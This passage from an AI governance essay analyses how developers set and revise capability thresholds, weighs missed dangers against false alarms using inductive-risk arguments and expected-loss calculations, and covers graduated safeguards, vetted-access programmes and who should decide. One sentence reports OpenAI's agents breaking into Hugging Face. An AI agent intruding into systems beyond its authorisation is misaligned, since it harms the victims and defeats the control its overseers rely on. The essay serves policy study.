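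The threshold for AI research proved even harder to define. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it addressed the case where help from AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose AI models used to improve ninefold a year and still do, but would now improve only threefold a year if researchers had no help from AI. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without that help, because two threefold improvements make a ninefold one, but the pace hasn't changed.

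Anthropic decided that this case would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating. The exclusion fits that purpose, although a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research. The current wording also uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much as its baseline, whereas the February wording used progress from 2018 to 2024. The fastest pace can't be lower than the average, so this change could only make the threshold harder to reach.

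In August the company reported that it had not reached this threshold but was less confident of that than before, according to SiliconANGLE. In the November filing that Zinner quotes, it announced that it had reached the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. The 2025 policy would have required at least enough security to stop state-level thieves if a doubling was projected. For the same projection, the current policy calls for ambitious research into such security, complete records of AI development inside the company, and published risk reports with outside review.

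Weaker consequences reduce protection, but they also make it easier for a company to admit that it has reached a threshold. One would expect Anthropic's announcement if the old consequences had discouraged honest findings, but also if AI research had simply sped up.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). That limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, revised that month, OpenAI can release a model with a High capability once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development. The change is smaller than it seems, because a highly capable model with good safeguards could have counted as medium risk under the old rules.

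Critics objected more to the vagueness of the new rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. It also warned that the High threshold for hacking requires automation, although AI might make human hackers far more dangerous before it can replace them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz doubted that ordinary layers of safeguards would be enough at either the High or the Critical level. He also warned that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete, and such omissions make it harder for outsiders to notice when a company has loosened a rule.

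The revised framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

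These conditions require more than matching the rival, and the public announcement would let outsiders object. But the judgement about overall risk is harder to check, and small increases by several developers can add up.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. It reasoned that these safeguards do society much less good if others don't use them. Anthropic's reasoning a year later was similar and has the same weakness, which is that a developer may drop its safeguards when a careless rival has made the world more dangerous.

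Developers sometimes resist this pressure. When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical hacking capability in Astra in August 2026, it paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions. But this was weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another lapse would have been unusually embarrassing. A company without a recent incident might find it harder to accept the same restrictions.

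### Should a threshold rise after a false alarm?

The argument for raising a threshold after an apparent false alarm is that the developer restricted a model that turned out to be harmless, so it should require more capability before restricting the next one. This assumes that the alarm was false, that the threshold rather than the test was at fault, and that the developer has correctly judged how much harm each error does.

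A lack of attacks does little to show that the alarm was false. Suppose a flagged model has a 30% chance of being capable, and that a capable model would cause one serious incident every 50 years on average without safeguards. If the safeguards prevent 60% of incidents, a year without one lowers the probability that the model is capable only from 30% to 29.8%. Ten such years lower it to about 28%. Better tests of the model would be far more informative.

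If an alarm was false, the model had not reached the threshold and the test was wrong. Raising the threshold in response assumes instead that the threshold was too low, and it leaves the faulty test in place. If a developer's quick biology tests flag every model today, a higher threshold based on the same kind of test will probably have the same problem within a few releases.

A threshold is too low if the model had the ability and the ability proved harmless. People who want a higher threshold often mean this when they talk about a false alarm, but they need evidence that the ability is harmless. GPT-2 is a fairly good example, since its full release led to no known major disinformation campaign. Anthropic made a similar claim about autonomous replication in 2024, but its list of changes gave the conclusion without the evidence.

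Even a proven false alarm doesn't show that the developer misjudged the costs, because a developer with a high cost ratio should expect many false alarms. Learning that safeguards cost more than expected, or that a miss would do less harm, could justify a change. In the hacking example, doubling the cost of safeguards from $3 million to $6 million raises *p** from 10% to 20%, but a model with a 30% chance of being capable would still need them.

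A developer is also likely to learn much more about the effects of a false alarm than about the harm from a miss. After a few months it knows how many customers complained and how much revenue it lost, while the harm from a miss is as uncertain as before. It may then give the known effects too much weight. It should check whether it can make the safeguards cheaper, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, before deciding to apply them to fewer models.

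The argument for raising a threshold works if good tests confirm that the model has the capability, people have had access to it without safeguards for long enough for harm to appear, and little harm has followed. Few cases meet those conditions, because safeguards prevent the unrestricted access that would provide the evidence.

### Telling a correction from erosion

Mowshowitz points out that if developers could never relax a rule, it would be too risky for them to make a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for relaxing rules, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold, and thinks developers should sometimes honour a threshold even if they have come to believe that the case shouldn't count. Otherwise a commitment made in advance doesn't constrain developers in the situation it was made for.

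A justified correction should rest on new evidence about the danger, not on the cost of the safeguards or the fact that models now reach the threshold. The developer should publish its reason before it tests the next model, or apply the old wording to any model already in testing. It should also say which of the four changes it is making and report what it would have found under the old wording.

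Outside reviewers should see the evidence and be free to publish their disagreement. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report in this way. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk was very low, although later evidence suggested that the model couldn't do research in some key areas.

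Anthropic's removal of the entry-level researcher threshold is a useful case for applying these criteria. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could fully replace such a researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

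Anthropic offered no new evidence that a model with this ability would be less dangerous than it had thought. Its announcement cited rivals, ambiguous tests and slow governments as reasons for the rewrite, but didn't say why this particular threshold had to be removed. The timing is less damning, because Anthropic had already cleared Opus 4.6 under the old wording and so wasn't excusing a model that had crossed the threshold. But it removed the rule just as the rule was becoming hard to satisfy, and it announced its much stronger Mythos Preview in April.

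The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to provide some independence, but the policy doesn't require a published outside review of a change. METR could test Anthropic's reasoning about the danger when it reviewed the risk report, but that review came in May, too late to influence the decision to drop the threshold.

Anthropic replaced part of what it removed. Version 3.0 added a threshold for sabotage that applies as soon as it is plausible that a model could make a later catastrophe much more likely, and the new risk reports cover all of the company's public models and some internal ones. Some of the analysis therefore comes earlier than it would have under the old policy. But Anthropic no longer promises to show that the risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher. By these criteria, the change looks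 more like erosion than correction, although it gave the public more information. Anthropic could have kept the old threshold in its risk reports and said when a model passed it, even if passing it no longer required any safeguards.

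## Who should decide how the two errors are weighed

When a company sets or rewrites its own thresholds, it chooses how much risk other people will face. A government could make that choice instead. Testers also make part of that choice, often without noticing, when they decide how to mark a doubtful answer.

### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because of this risk, scientists can't leave ethics to other people. The argument goes like this:

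1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists make ethical judgements as part of their job.

Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want much stronger evidence to accept that the drug was safe than to accept that the buckles were sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

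"This model is below the threshold" is a hypothesis, and the break-even rule is consistent with Rudner's view of how much evidence it needs. Somebody still has to choose *R* to apply the rule. A developer should be at least 99% sure that the model is below the threshold if *R* is 100, but only 90% sure if *R* is 9.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is and let each user decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Suppose tests show that a vaccine is probably free of live polio virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the vaccine is virus-free will mislead one of them. Always applying the standard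 needed for the highest stakes doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake.

Findings about AI models also have several users. In the earlier hacking example, a 5% chance of the capability was low enough for the developer to host the model without extra safeguards, but too high for it to publish the weights. Reporting only that the model was "below the threshold" would support the right choice about hosting but the wrong one about publishing.

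Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view. The objection often matters little in practice. If *R* is 100, a developer should add safeguards whether the reported probability is 25% or 35%. It matters more near the break-even point, where a report of 0.8% means no safeguards and 1.2% means safeguards.

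Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that value judgements enter much earlier, when scientists choose methods and classify data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how common liver cancer was. Classing the doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while classing them as cancerous risks needless regulation. Opponents of Maine's water-quality standards used an industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides to weaken those standards.

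Scientists could instead include their uncertainty about each slide in the final result. Douglas replies that they often can't measure that uncertainty. For example, epidemiologists rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable they are.

AI testers make similar choices when they decide how long to let a model work on a task or how to treat missing data. For example, METR discovered that Anthropic had chosen to count a missing survey answer as a negative one. A reader who sees only the final probability can't tell whether such choices raised or lowered it.

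Betz thinks scientists can avoid the problem by weakening their claims until there is no serious doubt about them (*In defence of the value free ideal*, 2013). They can report the result for every plausible reading of the slides instead of choosing one. If they don't know enough to give a probability, they can give a range, or say only that something is possible. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, gives similar guidance. It distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a process that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each. Betz favors this approach because he thinks elected institutions should choose a society's goals, not a handful of experts.

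This debate is still open. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* objects that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientific advisers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form their reports have to take. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey's answer again.

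Hedging can also leave out information needed for decisions on capability thresholds. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra is the kind of claim Betz recommends, because it makes the uncertainty explicit and is almost certainly true. But it would be just as true if the chance were 2% as if it were 60%. If *R* is 100, the safeguards are worth having at either probability, but if *R* is 9, they are worth having only at 60%. Testers should therefore hedge only as much as their evidence requires, and give at least a rough range whenever they can.

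### Marking a doubtful answer

In the earlier test of ten questions, a model has the capability if at least seven of its answers are correct. The grader is sure that five answers are right and two are wrong, and thinks each of the other three has a 40% chance of being right.

| What the grader does with the doubtful answers | What the developer hears | Decision if *R* = 1 | Decision if *R* = 100 |
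|---|---|---|---|
| Passes them, to be safe | Score of 8 | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Fails them, for lack of proof | Score of 5 | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Reports the doubt | 35% chance of at least 7 | No safeguards | Safeguards |

Only the grader who reports the doubt leads the developer to the better decision under both weightings of the two errors. The other two graders have in effect chosen a weighting for the developer, who won't know they have done so.

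The 35% figure is correct only if the three answers are right or wrong independently. If they all use the same unfamiliar method, they are probably all right or all wrong, and the chance that the model has the capability is 40%. So graders should also say why they are unsure. A grader who can't settle on a single figure like 40% can give a range. If each doubtful answer has between a 20% and a 60% chance of being right, and the answers are independent, the chance that the model has the capability is between 10% and 65%. Even a 10% chance justifies safeguards at any *R* above about 9.

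Some tests let graders record only a pass or a fail, which is the kind of constraint Steele has in mind. A grader who is unsure about an answer then has to risk one error or the other, and risking a false alarm is reasonable if a miss would do far more harm. But the people responsible for the decision should set a rule and write it down, for example by telling graders to pass any answer with at least a 20% chance of being right. They can then allow for the rule when they read the score, which nobody could do if each grader privately chose their own.

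### How caution compounds

Suppose that the assessors who combine the test results want to be careful, so they report odds of danger five times as high as they believe. The decision-maker doesn't know this and applies an *R* of 100, which means adding safeguards whenever the reported odds are above 1 to 100, and so whenever the assessors' real odds are above 1 to 500. The effective cost ratio is therefore 500, which nobody chose, and the break-even probability has fallen from about 1% to 0.2%.

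In the running example, the test with the lower pass mark cleared 765 models, 5 of them capable, and the developer was right to leave the safeguards off. If assessors inflate the odds fivefold, they report a 3.2% chance of the capability instead of 0.65%, and all 765 models get safeguards. This prevents 5 misses, which together are as bad as 500 false alarms, but causes 760 false alarms.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described the same pattern at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. For its estimates of the greatest individual risk, it assumed that somebody spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. It also used data from the most sensitive strain of animal. Each assumption may look prudent by itself, but their effects multiply. If assessors double each of five factors that are multiplied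 together, the estimate is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning chemical, switching between two values for each of three factors changed the estimated risk 35,000-fold.

Exaggerating some risks more than others also distorts priorities. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. Likewise, a developer whose biology team is more cautious than its cybersecurity team could put its best safeguards on biological risks even when cyber risks are greater.

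Decision-makers who notice the exaggeration may discount the odds that assessors report. If they divide all reported odds by five, and one assessor has reported honestly, the effective ratio for that assessor's model is 20 and *p** is 4.8%. Hidden caution can therefore cause false reassurance as well as false alarms.

Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to report how likely each estimate is to be correct, and policymakers to use the average weighted by those probabilities. If a chemical has a 90% chance of causing one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance of causing ten, the average is about two. Anyone who thinks cancer is worse than other causes of death should give cancer deaths more weight in the decision rather than overstate their number. For AI, this means extra concern about catastrophes should be included in *R*, where everyone can see it and nobody adds it twice.

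The US National Academies agree that average estimates minimise the social cost of errors. They add that cautious estimates lead to overspending on risk control but also to lower health risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt even that benefit, because spending on an exaggerated risk may take money away from controlling a real one.

An assessor who knows that a test misses a fifth of capable models should raise the estimate to account for them. This isn't exaggeration, because the unadjusted figure would be wrong. The assessor should record the adjustment, or someone later in the process may make it again.

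### Private and public cost ratios

A developer that calculates correctly may still require the wrong level of evidence for society, because it bears different shares of the two errors' costs. Suppose a miss costs society $1 billion and a false alarm costs $10 million, so *R* is 100 and *p** is about 1%. The developer bears 5% of the cost of a miss, through lawsuits and lost customers, and half the cost of a false alarm, through lost revenue. These come to $50 million and $5 million, so its ratio is 10 and its break-even probability is about 9%. If a model has a 5% chance of having the capability, safeguards make the public better off but the developer worse off.

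More generally, the developer's ratio is

*R* × (its share of the cost of a miss) / (its share of the cost of a false alarm).

The developer's share of the harm from false reassurance shrinks as the damage grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Its lost revenue can also overstate the harm from a false alarm, since a customer who switches to a rival costs the developer a sale but may do society very little harm.

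A company could instead be biased toward more caution than the public would want. A single notorious attack might ruin it, while its users bear nearly all the harm from clumsy restrictions.

Regulators probably tend towards excessive caution too, at least with drugs, because, as FEE argued, they suffer more from harmful approvals than from delays. This may help explain why the usual standard for drug trials looked far too strict for the deadliest diseases. Suppose an AI regulator felt half the harm of a miss, through blame, but only 5% of the harm of a false alarm. It would then treat a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and its break-even probability would be 0.1%, a tenth of the public's. Moving the decision from developers to this regulator would replace one bias with the opposite one.

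An AI regulator might hear more complaints about its caution than a drug regulator does, but only if it restricts something people already use. Security experts protested the June 2026 export controls within days. If the government had blocked Fable 5 before its launch, far fewer people would have known what they were missing.

### Limits set by regulators

For the most part, companies still decide how much risk from their models is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that they do this implicitly whenever they develop or release a model. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk, and want society to discuss how much it will accept. Setting a limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to assess its model's risk first and then decide that this level is acceptable.

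The company would still have a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more outside assessors. Different assessors could also estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor could easily skew the overall estimate. Regulators have some information of their own, such as intelligence about who might attack, while companies know more about what their models can do.

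Other industries already have numerical limits for risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, companies in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

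A limit on risk would also determine how much evidence a developer needs. Suppose a regulator allows each model at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious attack, and a capable model without safeguards would cause one every 50 years on average. The developer may then leave the safeguards off only if

*p* × 0.02 ≤ 0.0001,

so *p* can be at most 0.5%. That is the same standard as an *R* of 199. The regulator has chosen a cost ratio without putting a price on anything, and people who think that 199 is too high or too low can argue about it openly. The number of models matters as well. If 20 models each just met the limit, the chance of at least one serious attack would be about 1 in 500 per year.

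The European Union has gone further than most towards taking the final decision away from companies. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer's judgement. The EU's AI Act requires measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but the Commission must still decide case by case how much risk is too much.

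Fines can also bring a developer's cost ratio closer to the public's. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million. In the example above, a one-in-ten chance of that fine after a miss would raise the developer's cost from $50 million to $110 million and lower its break-even probability from 9% to 4.3%. This works only if the miss itself can lead to a fine, and a company that followed the rules and made an honest mistake might not be fined.

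### What experts said in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should set thresholds. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the OECD and GovAI, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though only about 127 answered the question about who should set thresholds.

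| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants were especially worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay within the limits (1.44). They strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They agreed much less about how to justify a limit on risk. Expert opinion, limits from other industries, and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. The average rating for using a risk limit as a strict rule was zero.

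Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the survey never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea. It also predates the EU's new powers and the models that have caused the most alarm. Still, of the 98 statements, respondents disagreed most strongly with the one about companies deciding alone. People who worked for companies were less keen on some forms of oversight. Their average rating was 0.5 for the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

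A mixed panel could balance the developer's bias against the regulator's, although its members might just compromise between their own interests. It would help if the panel published how many times worse it considers one error than the other, and why. Some participants worried that members of the public would lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a stronger reason to exclude them from grading virology answers than from judging how much worse an attack is than a delayed medicine.

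### Amodei's proposals and their critics

In the United States, some of the most prominent proposals have come from a developer, Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei argued in June that AI models need rigorous testing and auditing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes laws requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

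In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei argues that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has already voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

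These proposals would separate some of the roles that a company now combines. Embedded evaluators could report how likely a model is to be dangerous, much as Jeffrey wanted, and the government could decide whether that risk was too high. But even with the power to block training, the government would need a standard for how much risk justifies using it. If companies set that standard, they would keep most of their present influence.

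In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised this worry about an earlier essay in which Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture".

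A company's stake in a proposal is a reason to examine its details, not to reject it. Expensive assessments could protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, while a government veto could do it great harm. Amodei and Karpf agree more on the main point than the criticism suggests. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may pass a law, though Stanton expects that the White House may respond coldly.

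Members of both parties have already negotiated one bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. In a commentary on it, LawAI, a legal research institute, warns about a government using powers never designed for AI against AI companies without due process. By Anthropic's account, the June export controls fit that description. A law could require officials to publish, as far as secrecy allows, how likely they think the danger is and how they weigh it against the harm from a restriction. A company could then challenge the estimate of the danger with better tests, and the public could challenge the weighing through its representatives.

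## Graduated safeguards and further testing

Disagreement about *R* matters most when one test decides between full safeguards and none. In the running example, a clean result left a 1.16% chance that the model had the capability, so full safeguards were the better choice if *R* was 100, and no safeguards if it was 50. Developers with those two ratios would disagree much less if they could choose intermediate safeguards or learn more before deciding.

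### A third option

Suppose the developer could also apply partial safeguards, such as blocking only the most dangerous requests and watching for suspicious accounts. These would impose a fifth of the burden of full safeguards and prevent four-fifths of the harm. The losses below are in units of one false alarm, with an *R* of 100.

| Choice | Cost if capable | Cost if not capable |
|---|---|---|
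| No safeguards | 100 | 0 |
| Partial safeguards | 20 | 0.2 |
| Full safeguards | 0 | 1 |

Leaving the safeguards off is now best below a probability of 0.25%, partial safeguards are best from there to 3.8%, and full safeguards are best above that. These two break-even points replace the single one at 0.99%. If *R* is 50, partial safeguards are best between 0.5% and 7.4%. At 1.16%, both developers should therefore choose partial safeguards.

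More generally, let *a* be the burden of the partial safeguards as a share of the full burden, and *b* the share of the harm they fail to prevent. Partial safeguards become better than none when the odds of the capability, *p*/(1 − *p*), reach *a*/((1 − *b*)*R*). Full safeguards become better than partial ones at odds of (1 − *a*)/(*bR*). The first threshold is lower than the second only if *a* + *b* is less than 1, so a measure with half the burden is worth having only if it prevents more than half of the harm. Developers tend to know *a* much better than *b*, as Anthropic's figures for its biology classifier showed.

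The developer can also tighten or drop partial safeguards on a hosted model as evidence comes in. Publishing weights in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, is another intermediate option, but the developer can't recall weights it has already published.

A middle option makes both errors less severe but some of them more common. Models with a probability between 0.25% and 0.99% get partial safeguards instead of none, and those between 0.99% and 3.8% get partial safeguards instead of full ones. It is also an easy compromise for a committee that can't agree, even when the evidence is strong. At a probability of 20%, partial safeguards have an expected loss of 4.2, compared with 0.8 for full ones.

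### Warning levels for partial progress

When a threshold is defined by a complete weapon, a developer can clear a model because one step is missing or untested. One proposal would keep such thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would cover a step that used to hold attackers back, and would depend on something the developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to adding safeguards if a measurement reached a set level. Progress on a few steps would then be enough to trigger a response, and the developer would have to justify not responding.

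Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, and that the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. If Anthropic had set a warning level of 10 days beforehand, only Mythos 5.2 would have reached it, and outsiders could have checked this.

But nobody knows how much saving 10 days adds to the danger, since faster planning may do little to help someone with the lab work. More triggers also mean more false alarms. If a developer tests six steps and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 26% when the errors are independent. Requiring two positive results would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 3%, but might miss a model that helps only with the one step that had been stopping attackers.

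Choosing the right steps requires experts who know where attackers get stuck, and publishing a detailed list of those steps could help attackers. A developer can rewrite a warning level as easily as a threshold, so the earlier tests for distinguishing a correction from erosion apply here too.

### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

Much of the burden of safeguards comes from treating all users alike. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, routinely write code that exploits software flaws, and so do criminals. Anthropic wrote that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority. It planned to block requests for such code in Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists this kind of access control as one of five current safeguard practices.

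The first large programme was for cyber defence. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It later extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October 2026 it moved the members into a three-tier programme (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

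| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

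Individuals have to show a government photo ID. A small testing firm that wants Red Team access needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. By default, Anthropic also keeps records of approved users' activity to look for misuse.

Biologists waited longer. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, but on 27 August Anthropic was only enrolling the first life scientists in a Mythos programme, and other biologists still had to use its Opus models. In the earlier example, 1,000 researchers each lost $5,000 worth of work a week, so an 11-week wait would cost $55 million. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program that researchers can apply to.

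OpenAI has similar programmes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organizations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. Its terms cover controls against misuse by insiders, such as a named person who oversees access, and require the organization to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

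How good does the vetting have to be? Imagine that 1% of the people who ask for help with exploits are attackers, and that answering an attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a professional. Without vetting, the developer should block everyone, because 1% is well above the break-even point of 0.1%. If vetting approves 90% of the professionals and 2% of the attackers, only about 0.02% of approved users are attackers, and the developer should help them. If it approves 10% of the attackers, their share is 0.11%, and the developer should go back to blocking everyone. So in this example the vetting has to stop about 91% of attackers, including any who steal an approved user's account. (This assumes that everybody sends the same number of requests.)

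Account theft may be the harder problem. Anthropic already requires organizations in the programme to replace their access keys every seven days. From 15 December it will require even the lowest tier to use phishing-resistant logins.

Neither company says on its programme pages how many applicants it has turned away or how many approved users have misused a model. The closest thing to public evidence of misuse is the government's suspicion about the South Korean telecoms company on the Mythos list, which was never publicly proved. There is more evidence of needless restriction. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. It now warns there that Red Team reviews are taking more than two weeks because of high demand. Independent researchers can't apply for that tier.

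Vetting therefore reduces the harm from false alarms about a model, but it can produce both false reassurance and false alarms about the people being vetted. It also reduces how much evidence the developer needs before restricting everyone else. If vetted access removed 70% of the harm from a false alarm, an *R* of 100 would become 333, and *p** would fall from about 1% to 0.3%.

The programmes also give AI companies a new kind of power because, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out, they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that Anthropic rejects has to compete with those it accepted. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, which would partly address this concern.

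Some defenders can benefit from a model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into security tools. Under the current programme, an approved firm can sell a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. These limits make the model much less useful to an attacker. But wider access may not make software safer at the same rate, because people also have to fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

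### What another test is worth

A developer can also look for better evidence before it decides. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of having the capability, and the loss is again 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Without another test, the expected loss is 3 if the developer leaves the safeguards off and 0.97 if it adds them, so it should add them.

Now suppose that a second test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and that the developer follows its result. The test misses a capable model with probability 0.03 × 0.05, and flags a harmless one with probability 0.97 × 0.10. The expected cost is

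0.03 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.97 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.15 + 0.097 = 0.247.

The test lowers the expected loss by 0.72, so it is worth running if the test and any delay together add less than 0.72 to that loss. The test's value depends heavily on the starting probability.

| Starting probability | Lowest cost without the test | Cost if the developer follows the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
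| 1% | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0 |

The test is most valuable near the break-even probability, where the developer is least sure what to do. At a probability of 20%, following a clean result would make things worse. If the partial safeguards described above are available, the developer already has an option with an expected loss of 0.79 at a probability of 3%, which lowers the value of the test from 0.72 to 0.55.

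Delay need not do much harm if the developer keeps the safeguards on in the meantime, which is one use of precautionary activation. If the model will be in use for a year and harm builds up steadily, a four-week test can still save 48/52 of the 0.72, or 0.67. Slow laboratory trials save less, and one that took the full year would save nothing.

Better testing reduces both errors, but a developer could also keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of wrongly placing a capable model below the threshold. If the developer runs five independent versions and relies on the most reassuring result, that chance rises to 23%. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many tests to run and how to combine the results.

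### Shared blind spots

The calculation assumes that the second test catches 95% of the capable models that the first one missed. That is too optimistic if both tests have the same weakness. A grader who failed a correct answer because the method was unfamiliar will probably fail it again, and so will a colleague with the same training.

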